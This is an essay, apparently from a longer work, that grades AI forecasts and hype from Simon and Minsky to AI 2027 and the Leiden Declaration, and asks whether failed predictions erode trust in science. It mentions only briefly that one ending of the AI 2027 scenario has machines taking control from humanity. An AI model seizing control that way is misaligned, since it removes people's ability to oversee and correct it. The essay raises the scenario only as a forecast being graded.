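Herbert Simon, a founder of AI who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, predicted with his colleague Allen Newell in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. The chess prediction took forty years to come true. The theorem prediction came true in 1996 on a loose reading of "important", but not until 2026 on a stricter one. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. More than four decades after that deadline, the best AI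 agent still falls short of a professional on most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, all of which people can do at a computer.

An article in Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as predicting that within three to eight years a machine would be able to read Shakespeare and grease a car. Minsky later insisted that the reporter had misquoted him. But he had written in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation, so the magazine at most exaggerated his optimism.

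According to Grba's *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), AI researchers have made bold predictions since the field began, partly because its core concepts are vague and partly because exaggeration is rewarded. Simon and Minsky also assumed that tasks a toddler finds easy would be easier for machines than tasks educated people find hard, such as proving theorems in logic, which their programs could already do. Seeing, walking and picking up a cup turned out to be much harder for machines than logic.

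### Radiologists and other recent misses

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. In May 2025, the New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training posts in 2025. Radiologists widely use AI to measure organs, sharpen images and move urgent scans to the front of the queue.

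Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That fairly describes his technical forecast. But radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and deal with cases that no program has handled before. Doctors may also order more scans as each one becomes cheaper to read. Hinton knew much less about hospitals than he did about neural networks. A medical student who took his career advice would have given up a secure and very well-paid job.

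AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five forecasts by September and graded four as misses. The misses are the radiologist forecast, Musk's, Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The one hit is the forecast of gold at the mathematics olympiad. The 20% success rate is weak evidence about AI forecasts in general, because five is a tiny sample and the site picks "the loudest public predictions", which are probably less reliable than quiet ones. Altman's grade is harsh, since he wrote that agents "may" join the workforce in 2025, and by September of that year Anthropic's coding agent was earning more than $500 million a year.

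### AI winters

Researchers call the periods when AI funding and interest fell sharply "AI winters". In the usual account, researchers win a grant by promising a lot, deliver something useful but much smaller, and lose the funder's confidence. Other funders notice, and good projects lose their funding along with bad ones.

In 1966 a committee advising the US government reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and most of the funding for it stopped. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that no part of AI had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. Britain then stopped supporting AI research at all but a few universities. In 1984 Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank warned a meeting of AI researchers that business enthusiasm had become excessive and that a "winter", a collapse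 in interest and funding, would follow. Companies were then buying "expert systems", programs that applied hand-written rules to tasks such as configuring computers. The market for the specialised machines that ran many of these programs collapsed in 1987.

Accounts differ on how much of this was due to hype. The roboticist Hans Moravec blamed his colleagues. He said they had promised the Pentagon's research agency too much, and when they fell short, they felt unable to promise less in the next proposal, so they promised more. But in 1969 Congress told the military to fund only research with a direct military use, which hurt open-ended projects regardless of what anyone had promised. The specialised machines of the 1980s lost their market partly because ordinary workstations had become as fast and much cheaper. The historian Thomas Haigh argued in 2023 that the first AI winter never happened,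 because the field as a whole kept growing during the 1970s.

The best evidence against hype comes from Britain, where Lighthill explicitly compared the results of AI research with what researchers had promised. In America, disappointment explains why some funders felt cheated, but it does not fully explain the funding cuts.

### The tournament of 2022

The tournament in which superforecasters and specialists estimated the risks of this century also included short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. One was whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students, by 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. In July 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep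 Think scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold.

Williams cites this forecast as evidence that believers in imminent superintelligence have a better record of prediction than many of their critics. The strength of that evidence depends on how one scores a forecast given as a probability.

#### The Brier score

The usual method for scoring forecasts comes from Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. Each forecast is a probability *p* between 0 and 1, and the outcome *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for that forecast is (*p* − *o*)². A forecaster's overall score is the average over many forecasts, and lower scores are better.

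For the olympiad, the superforecasters score (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95, and the specialists score 0.84. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% would score 0.25. Simon said machines "will" do any work a man can do. That was in effect a forecast of 100%, which scores 1, the worst possible.

If no machine had won gold, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005, which is almost perfect, and the person who said 50% would still have scored 0.25. A single question can therefore make the same forecasters look brilliant or foolish. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Someone who gives a 2.3% chance to each of a hundred unrelated events should expect two or three of them to happen. If two do, her average score is about 0.02, far better than the 0.25 she would get by always saying 50%.

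So one event is weak evidence. But the tournament had three other questions about how well language models would do on standard tests, and the models beat expectations on all of them. Across the four questions, superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists gave it 24.6%. That gives Brier scores of about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the specialists, and either group would have done better by saying 50% every time. The four questions are closely related, though. Anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would get all of them wrong, so the results are better evidence of one large mistake than of four separate ones.

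The specialists were also more hopeful than the superforecasters about green technology, and this made their forecasts less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters expected $4.50, and the real price was $7.50. Perhaps specialists understood AI better, or they may expect more from technology in general, and AI happened to be the field where that made them more accurate. The typical member of either group did no better than a formula that extended the existing trend.

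An investor's annual *State of AI Report* has a longer record. By its own count, it made 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A reader can't tell how good the forecaster was from the 48% hit rate without knowing how likely each event seemed beforehand, because the same rate would be poor for near-certain events but superb for very unlikely ones.

### The wall

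In March 2022 Gary Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine Nautilus. He opened the essay with Hinton's forecast about radiologists, and argued that making neural networks larger would not make them reliable and that they needed to be combined with programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. ChatGPT appeared eight months later, and progress has since sped up.

"Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" gives no date or test for the wall, so its prediction can't be scored. Parts of the essay have held up. AI systems still make strange mistakes, and some language models now write proofs for the Lean program to check, which is the kind of partnership Marcus recommended. But most readers probably took the title to mean that progress was about to stall. Marcus used a famous overclaim to show that deep learning was overrated, but he went on to underestimate it.

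Benjamin Todd, who wrote *The case for AGI by 2030*, compares forecasts with the last eighteen months of AI progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI researchers by less. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand researchers, the median date for AI solving a mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI announced its solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd himself had given such an event only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who predicted this kind of progress. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

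Revenue also grew faster than forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. But the cautious forecasters were right about the wider economy. Most expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and Todd agrees there has been none.

Todd thinks only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly, because what they promised within six months usually took six to eighteen. But taking eighteen months instead of six is a threefold error, which is small only when predicting the decade rather than the year. He also studied a period of unusually fast progress. Someone who applied the same method to the twenty years after Simon's 1965 prediction would conclude that the pessimists were more reliable.

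### A scenario that held up

Daniel Kokotajlo made the best-known set of accurate predictions. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, his *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) described year by year how AI might develop. OpenAI later hired him, and he left in 2024 in a public dispute with the company. A blogger who now works with him wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* (Astral Codex Ten) that somebody who missed the date could mistake the 2021 piece for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history".

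*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025), written by an outsider, grades 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. Its yearly figures add up to 19 right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. The fully correct share falls from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024, as one would expect when predictions reach further ahead. The grader spent about an hour on the task and relied mostly on intuition. He marked as wrong a prediction that excitement about chatbots would fade in 2024, but a commenter called that prediction "completely on the money".

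Kokotajlo went through the rest of his predictions with an interviewer this year. According to *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), he correctly expected companies to go beyond enlarging their models, by letting them work longer before answering and having several AI agents check one another. He expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots by 2026, and the true number is higher. He was also right not to expect AI to raise economic growth by then.

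Kokotajlo underestimated how long chip factories would take to build. He was also wrong about propaganda. In his story, AI-driven persuasion and censorship had split Americans into political camps with separate internets by 2026, a prediction he thinks he "basically missed." Both mistakes concern how companies, governments and voters behave. The grader also thought Kokotajlo's technical predictions were better than his social ones, which matters because a forecast of catastrophe relies on both.

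Kokotajlo says he was partly lucky to get the exact years right. He also looks somewhat better at forecasting than he is, since many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021 and readers in 2026 pay attention to his piece because it turned out well. If a hundred people each guess ten coin tosses, the best of them will probably get eight or nine right. Kokotajlo probably does have skill, though, because a detailed story with dozens of parts is much harder to get right by luck.

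### The progress of "AI 2027"

Kokotajlo's next scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which he wrote with four others, appeared in April 2025. It describes AI taking over the work of AI research during 2027, with superintelligence following soon after. In one of its two endings, machines take control from humanity. In November 2025 the team added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians, the dates by which they gave a 50% chance, were somewhat later. Both can be true, because the combined chance of many later years can be greater than the chance of the single most likely year. But people who saw only the title could not have known that the medians were later, and the front page did not spell this out for the first seven months.

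AI Futures Project has graded the predictions in its AI 2027 scenario several times. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that real progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but scores on a standard programming test were 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. The two estimates are not comparable, because the team had by then dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including those about tests in mid-2025, and this may explain part of the rise. The scenario also predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by the middle of 2026, which had not happened.

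METR then reported on the acceleration at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR is right, AI now makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, which puts this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. The team is known for expecting AI to move fast, and it had updated its own forecasting model less than three months earlier. Yet even the member who expected the fastest progress had got less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. If the speed-up is real, that forecast has a Brier score above 0.92, nearly as bad as the superforecasters' on the olympiad.

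The forecasters now all expect that in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows things down, a company will have AI systems it would choose over the best human researchers working without AI. Their forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. Publicly revising a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, and few forecasters do it so openly. But METR would not be surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If one uncertain report can move a forecast so far, listeners should treat any single date from it as provisional.

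### The letter to Ursula von der Leyen

Scientists have also protested collectively against what they considered hype. In a speech at the Annual EU Budget Conference on 20 May 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen asked for a budget that could adapt to surprises. She said that when officials negotiated the current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and that they now expected it "already next year". EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, reprinted the passage.

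In November, 73 scientists asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to retract her comment on AI. They called it "unscientific and inaccurate" in a letter whose opening is quoted in the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025). After a lengthy request for documents, they had learned from the Commission that the comment rested on remarks by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip-maker Nvidia. The scientists wrote that these were "marketing statements" and that von der Leyen was damaging Europe's reputation as a source of scientific knowledge by repeating them without independent checks. They also asked her to seek impartial evidence, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI next year, only saying that progress was faster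 than older forecasts had suggested.

Reports overstated Ursula von der Leyen's claim. She had said AI would "approach" human-level reasoning, which MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) changed to "reach". The National's headline was *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025), although she had been talking about human reasoning, a much lower bar. A week later, two signatories of the scientists' letter made a similar change in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025), writing that she had echoed executives' claims about AGI and superintelligence. In the letter itself, those terms describe what the executives had claimed.

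Von der Leyen predicted that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026, and the scientists called this inaccurate before the year had begun. That was a confident forecast of their own, and it has turned out badly. In 2026 AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, so it would be odd to deny that such systems approach human reasoning, at least in mathematics. They remain uneven, and von der Leyen's phrase is vague enough that a determined critic could still call it false. Vagueness would have been a good objection, but the scientists didn't raise it. They also contrasted the executives' claims with "empirical evidence and formal proof", which is too much to ask of any statement about the next year.

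Their complaint about sources still holds. A public official who relies on three executives with billions of dollars at stake, and consults no one independent, has done poor work even if the forecast turns out to be right. Two of the three also made failed predictions for 2025, listed above. Von der Leyen did not need the forecast, because her case for a flexible budget rested on how hard AI is to predict. The predicted date moved from 2050 to 2026 within one budget period, which supports that case whether or not the new date is correct.

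It is not yet clear whether the scientists were right that "baseless AI hype" was feeding a speculative bubble. Companies that earn $100 billion a year are selling a real product, but investors can overpay for a technology that works, as many did with railways.

### The Leiden Declaration

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published on 2 June 2026, sets out how mathematics should deal with AI. A working group of sixteen mathematicians and other scholars wrote it, the International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. Most of it is about professional conduct. Under the declaration, mathematicians should disclose when they use AI, take responsibility for errors and credit the people whose ideas the AI has drawn on.

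The phrase "Don't believe the hype" spread from the Leiden Declaration into news coverage. In the declaration, it heads one short recommendation that policymakers consult experts instead of relying on press releases, because AI companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do. An AFP report, published in The Star as *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*, said the declaration warned governments not to believe the hype about AI's "maths abilities". Other headlines were closer to the text. Nature's, one of those collected in Leiden University's *Leiden Declaration sparks global debate on the future of mathematics and AI*, was about mathematicians developing rules for AI use.

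The declaration does not deny that AI can do serious mathematics. Rodrigo Ochigame, a member of the working group, cited OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's 1946 conjecture to the press as a real result. Silicon Reckoner reports that he worried that the model was closed to outsiders and that related human ideas had not received proper credit. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, praised OpenAI's products in a company video the week before the declaration came out. He also supports the declaration, according to HUN-REN's *Researchers Unite to Promote Responsible Use of AI* (2026). Supporting the declaration's text is consistent with praising those products, though people who read only the headline might think otherwise.

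Within six months, AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who had read "don't believe the hype" as a forecast about mathematics would have been badly wrong. But the working group had limited its text to AI as it stood in May 2026, and most of its points do not depend on how capable AI is.

Its warning about plausible but faulty proofs applies less to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because a computer has checked every step. The mathematicians had recommended such checks where appropriate. They had also pointed out that a formal proof is only as good as the translation between the computer's language and the human one. People therefore still have to confirm that the statement in Lean, which is short enough to read even though the proof is not, really is the Riemann hypothesis.

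Their concern about understanding has become more pressing. They wrote that a proof should show why its conclusion is true as well as that it is true. Nobody will learn why the Riemann hypothesis holds by reading 17 million lines of code, and mathematicians may need years to extract the ideas. The group's objection to using mathematics as a measure of general reasoning still stands, though it is weaker than before. Mathematics suits AI training unusually well because a computer can check the answers automatically, so success there does not carry over to work where it is hard to say what a right answer is.

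Following the advice to consult experts can still lead to bad forecasts, a problem the declaration does not address. The experts in the December 2024 survey expected AI to need three decades for what it did in under two years. A minister who had asked them instead of reading press releases would have avoided the exaggeration but planned for much slower progress than occurred. She would have done better to ask mathematicians what AI had already achieved, and to ask several kinds of forecasters what it might do next and check their past scores.

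### From capability to catastrophe

In the 2022 tournament, the same people answered short-term questions and questions about the end of the century. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between their short-term accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risk were all close to zero. Being right about AI's abilities is therefore not a good reason to think someone is probably right about superintelligence and extinction too. Likewise, the superforecasters' failure on the olympiad is not much of a reason to reject their low estimate of extinction, and success would have been no reason to accept it.

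Forecasts of AI's capabilities and forecasts of human extinction need different evidence. A forecaster can predict a score on a mathematics test by extending a line through earlier scores, but there is no such record for extinction. A machine's proof in number theory isn't evidence of how machines will behave or how governments will respond. LeCun could therefore be right that language models won't kill anyone even if he is wrong about how far they will go, and Yudkowsky and Soares could correctly predict how powerful AI will become but not what it will do.

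Even a forecast of superintelligence alone goes well beyond what Kokotajlo has correctly predicted. Collier asked him how much the success of his 2021 forecast should raise confidence in "AI 2027", and he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." The 2021 forecast covered a few changes, from programs that predict text to programs that act on their own. "AI 2027" requires more changes, including entirely new AI designs and an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo argued that economists who dismissed unprecedented change two hundred years ago would not have believed anything that has happened since. Collier replied that at almost any moment in history, people who predicted that they would not live through an industrial revolution were right, and Kokotajlo agreed.

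The next large batch of the tournament's questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists gave it 9%. If he has, the superforecasters will have made another large error about AI capability, but their 0.38% forecast for extinction will still be untested.

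## Whether the hype harms the credibility of science

Failed promises have already cost AI researchers money, as in the AI winters. Some scientists fear a larger loss, that other scientists' claims about superintelligence will lead the public to stop believing scientists about vaccines or the climate. The clearest statement of this fear is an essay from the Museum of Science in Boston, published by the Boston Globe in July 2023, two months after the one-sentence statement on extinction. Its author was probably Tim Ritchie, the museum's president, who also used the essay's phrase "greet reality as a friend" in an interview about AI and the scientific method, Just Ask the Question's *Do we have the courage to greet reality as a friend?*. In the interview, Ritchie also discussed running a science museum in Alabama, where people often did not welcome science, so he knew that people distrust science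 for reasons unrelated to AI.

### The argument

The argument has four premises.

1. People hear claims about imminent superintelligence as science speaking, not as the opinions of a few individuals.
2. The claims fail, or they look insincere because the people making them carry on building the technology.
3. People then trust the speakers less.
4. The distrust spreads to scientists who never made such claims.

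Hype harms the credibility of science when the distrust it causes spreads to scientists who didn't exaggerate. For example, people may ignore a virologist because a computer scientist was wrong about something else. If people stopped believing only those who had exaggerated, they would be judging well, and there would be little to worry about.

Many scholars assert that hype harms the credibility of science. *Below the Surface* (2026), a paper on the resilience of science, says that hype "spends down public trust" and leaves people disappointed with science as a whole. It cites a 2013 article in support but gives no measurement. It also describes promises of imminent revolutions as "quickly forgotten", which does not obviously fit with the claim that they leave people disappointed. Thais makes the narrower claim that misleading statements about AI affect how society views the field. In their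 review of earlier work, Soto-Sanfiel and colleagues cite several authors who say that hype may erode trust in science, and two who disagree. Those two, Timothy Caulfield and Celeste Condit, argued in 2012 that the data do not consistently show harm, partly because audiences do not always believe the hype.

### Do people hear science speaking?

Some of the loudest voices on superintelligence, such as Altman and Musk, are businessmen, and much of the audience may not know that. According to *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions*, surveys have found that Americans generally can't name any living scientist. People who can't name a scientist may well mistake the head of an AI company for one.

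King's College London and the charity Sense about Science published a YouGov survey of 4,262 British adults on 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon's thread. Research Agenda's *Data* (2026) reports that 63% gave scientists at least seven out of ten for trust, and only 5% gave them three or less. But just 34% had high trust in scientists at private companies, compared with 42% for those in government. Coxon and Hubinger are company scientists, so they had less credibility to lose than a university professor would, and the public may more readily blame companies than science for their mistakes. But journalists introduce Hinton and Bengio by their prizes, and both have spent much of their careers at universities, so if their warnings come to look foolish, the embarrassment will be harder to confine to the industry.

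Some claims about AI have failed, including Musk's forecast for 2025 and Hinton's about radiologists. But most forecasters have recently underestimated AI, and a member of the public who heard in 2024 that AI would soon do original mathematics has no reason to feel cheated. The best-known extinction warnings, Coxon's and Hubinger's, have not reached their deadlines, so any argument that failed extinction warnings have already damaged science must be based on older, less famous ones.

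People who hype superintelligence can be accused of insincerity before their predictions come due. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* sums up OpenAI's strategy as "The paranoia is the marketing." The damage to credibility depends partly on how many people share that suspicion. The nearest figure comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, which has asked Americans how much they trust various scientists to act in the best interest of people like them. In its 2024 results, 36% had a lot or a great deal of such trust in scientists, and 12% in AI scientists. The question didn't ask for reasons, and people who had never heard a warning about extinction could still suspect AI scientists of wanting their jobs or their data.

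### What Americans think of AI scientists

The most detailed evidence comes from Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*. They surveyed a nationally representative panel of American adults about climate scientists in November 2023 (1,538 people), and about AI scientists and scientists in general in February 2024 (1,555) and February 2025 (1,716). An earlier wave in 2023 measured which media people used.

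The survey has thirteen statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers group them into five factors:

- credibility, which covers competence, trustworthiness and shared values
- prudence, which includes whether the science creates unintended consequences
- freedom from bias
- self-correction, such as catching mistakes and preventing fraud
- benefit to the country and to people like the respondent.

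AI scientists scored significantly lower overall than the other two groups in both years. Climate scientists and scientists in general did not differ significantly. These are some of the average scores, with negative statements reversed so that a higher number is always better:

| | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
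| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Don't cut corners | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.12 |
| Mistakes get caught | 3.22 | 3.37 | 3.22 |
| Benefit people like me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |

Walter and colleagues write that the perception of unintended consequences drives the difference between public views of AI scientists and of other scientists, but the public's doubts are broader than their paper's abstract suggests. AI scientists did score worst on unintended consequences. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's 2024 results, 59% agreed that AI scientists create unintended consequences and replace old problems with new ones, and 9% disagreed. But other scientists also score poorly on this statement. In 2025, the gap between AI scientists and scientists in general was smaller for unintended consequences (0.52)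 than for trustworthiness (0.59). Unintended consequences showed the largest gap only in the comparison with climate scientists, by a hundredth of a point.

None of the thirteen statements is about exaggeration. Someone who fully believed Hinton's warnings would strongly agree that AI science creates unintended consequences, and would therefore give AI scientists a low score for prudence. A low score on this item may thus show that people believe the warnings, which is nearly the opposite of scientists losing credibility.

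The trustworthiness score is a better measure of whether hype has hurt AI scientists' credibility, since people who feel misled should rate a speaker as less trustworthy. In 2024, 28% of people agreed that AI scientists are trustworthy, compared with 59% for scientists in general. Hype could explain this gap, but dislike of technology companies, fear for jobs, or unfamiliarity could explain it equally well. The 28% figure also doesn't mean that the other 72% think AI scientists lie, since about as many people disagreed as agreed and the average answer was close to the midpoint of the scale.

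Two other results count mildly against a penalty. Scores for AI scientists did not change significantly between 2024 and 2025, though they should have fallen if constant exposure to hype wore down trust. People who used social media more, and so presumably saw more of the hype, also rated AI scientists slightly higher than others did, even after adjusting for political views and use of other media. This is only a correlation, and enthusiasts may spend more time online. The last survey wave also came nineteen months before Coxon's thread.

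Political views made far less difference to opinions of AI scientists than to opinions of climate scientists or scientists in general. In 2025, liberals and conservatives were 0.28 points apart on AI scientists and 0.85 apart on scientists in general, and in 2023 they were 1.32 apart on climate scientists. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, Walter said that AI had not been politicised in the United States, "at least not yet". That may be changing, since YouGov found that fear of extinction has risen among liberals but not among conservatives.

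Low ratings also seem to matter less for AI research than for other science. In 2025 the five factors and ideology together accounted for 20% of the variation in support for federal funding of AI research, compared with 46% for science in general. Belief that the research was beneficial predicted support for AI funding about twice as strongly as belief that the researchers were credible.

### What false alarms do to trust

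Tornado warnings are the best-studied case of warnings that are usually false alarms. For about three in four American tornado warnings, no tornado touches down in the area and period covered. Forecasters worry about the "cry wolf effect", in which people learn to ignore the warnings.

Some evidence supports the concern that false alarms weaken later warnings. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornado casualties in areas with different false-alarm rates. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more where the rate was one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between areas) higher. Casualties are hard to misreport, but Simmons and Sutter could not observe whether the victims had ignored a warning.

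Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed people within a month of a tornado warning about what they had done. Respondents in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. The researchers estimated that an extra ten percentage points of false alarms lowered the odds of acting by about 18%. Almost 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms at one or two out of ten, although the actual rate was above 50% in most areas, and the actual rate did not predict the perceived one. People in counties with more false alarms therefore do not seem to have responded less because they consciously judged the forecasters unreliable. The researchers advised "significant caution" about their result.

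*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a larger study, found no cry wolf effect. Its four surveys covered more than 4,000 people in the American Southeast, and the average respondent's county had a false-alarm rate of nearly 90%. The actual rate did not predict whether people took shelter, but those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to do so. Perhaps people who pay close attention to the weather both notice more false alarms and take more precautions.

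The effect of false alarms on behaviour is uncertain even for tornadoes, and the evidence is harder to apply to superintelligence. A quarter of tornado warnings are followed by a tornado, which reminds people why the siren exists, whereas a warning of extinction can never build up a record of successes. People can take shelter in a few minutes, but slowing down a whole industry would be very expensive, and they may be less forgiving if it turns out to have been unnecessary. The weather service also has no product to sell, unlike some of those who warn about superintelligence. On the other hand, tornado warnings can come several times each spring, while a warning of extinction that runs to 2036 gives the public very few chances to learn to distrust it.

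People also care about why an alarm was false. When Trainor and colleagues asked respondents to define a false alarm, many volunteered an opinion on blame. Some described a reasonable warning about something that didn't happen, and others a warning that nobody should have given. People who trusted their local forecasters also believed there were fewer false alarms. This suggests that an AI scientist who explains the reasons for a warning, and has been straightforward before, could be wrong without being disgraced.

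Wording also affects trust. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* describes experiments in which people put more trust in a warning that gave the probability of a tornado than in the standard map, which shows an area at risk but no probability. But weather forecasters can check their percentages against thousands of past storms, and nobody can do that for estimates of the risk of extinction.

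### Fifty years of climate catastrophes

Forecasts of climate catastrophe are a closer match, since they concern a single global disaster and often come with a date. Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, collected 79 of them made since the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed. All 48 forecasts were wrong, according to Carnegie Mellon University's summary, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), and about 43% of the 79 mentioned no uncertainty about the date. On average, the 11 forecasts made before 2000 put the catastrophe 22 years away, and the 68 made later put it 21 years away.

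The failure rate is less damning than it sounds because, as Rode and Fischbeck themselves point out, people can only ever observe an apocalyptic forecast failing. Some of the forecasts may also not have failed. One of their examples is then Prince Charles, who repeatedly warned of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" unless people acted by a certain time. If he meant that collapse would be unavoidable by then, he could still be right even though it had not yet happened. But he replaced each deadline with a new one, which does count against him.

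The source of the forecasts matters more for the credibility of science. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts, and other people did so in fewer than half of theirs. Forecasts that mentioned uncertainty had fewer search results online. The public therefore heard most from the least careful forecasters, and any resulting distrust would fall on scientists who had mostly hedged. Some news reports similarly dropped the caveat Hinton gave on *Newsnight*.

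Rode and Fischbeck conclude that repeated failed forecasts of apocalypse can undermine trust in climate science, but their summary reports no measurement of trust. Walter and colleagues' data allow a rough check. After half a century of these forecasts, Americans rated climate scientists' trustworthiness at 3.62 out of 5, and that of scientists in general at 3.60 a few months later. Any damage from the 48 failed forecasts does not show in the national average. It may show in the political divide, because critics of climate science often quote failed forecasts to people who already distrust it. Britons do trust climate scientists less, with 54% reporting high trust, but King's College London's *Polarised trust in scientists driven by values, identity and politics* (2026) found that climate researchers also face the widest political divide of any field. Politics explains these differences at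 least as well as failed predictions do.

Rode and Fischbeck advise scientists to "think small" by making many short-term forecasts, regularly and with stated uncertainty, before asking the public to believe a large one. People can then learn how accurate the scientists are. AI researchers can follow this advice more easily than climate scientists, because AI changes so much in a single year. Short-term forecasts will not settle every question, though, since forecasters' accuracy about AI's abilities had almost no relation to their beliefs about extinction in the 2022 tournament.

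### Scientists who take sides

Warnings about superintelligence often come with demands for measures such as a pause or a ban. Many scientists fear that they will lose trust by campaigning, even if their facts are right.

In 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested whether advocacy harms a scientist's credibility. According to a co-author's article in The Conversation, they showed more than 1,200 American adults the biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. Depending on the version, he reported a finding, discussed policy options, urged people to act or recommended a specific measure. His credibility fell only when he called for new nuclear power plants, according to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not depend on which post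 people had read.

This is good news for scientists who want to speak up, but the experiment was limited. Wilson was a stranger who wrote a single post, and none of his predictions failed. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that the climate scientist Simon Donner, in a commentary on the study, welcomed the findings but warned against treating them as "a green light" to say anything without thinking of the repercussions. The findings probably apply to an AI researcher who says that the technology is dangerous and governments should act. They don't show how the public would respond to a researcher who claims that everyone will die. The nuclear result suggests that the effect also depends on the particular demand, so a call for safety testing, which most voters support, should harm a scientist's credibility less than a call for a policy that divides them.

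An experiment by Floyd Zhang, published in 2023, had a more worrying result. In 2021 Zhang surveyed more than 4,000 Americans and told a random subset that the scientific journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020. Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less, and were considerably less likely to ask for its articles on vaccines when Zhang offered them. They also trusted scientists in general less. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose, and the endorsement changed few people's opinions of either candidate.

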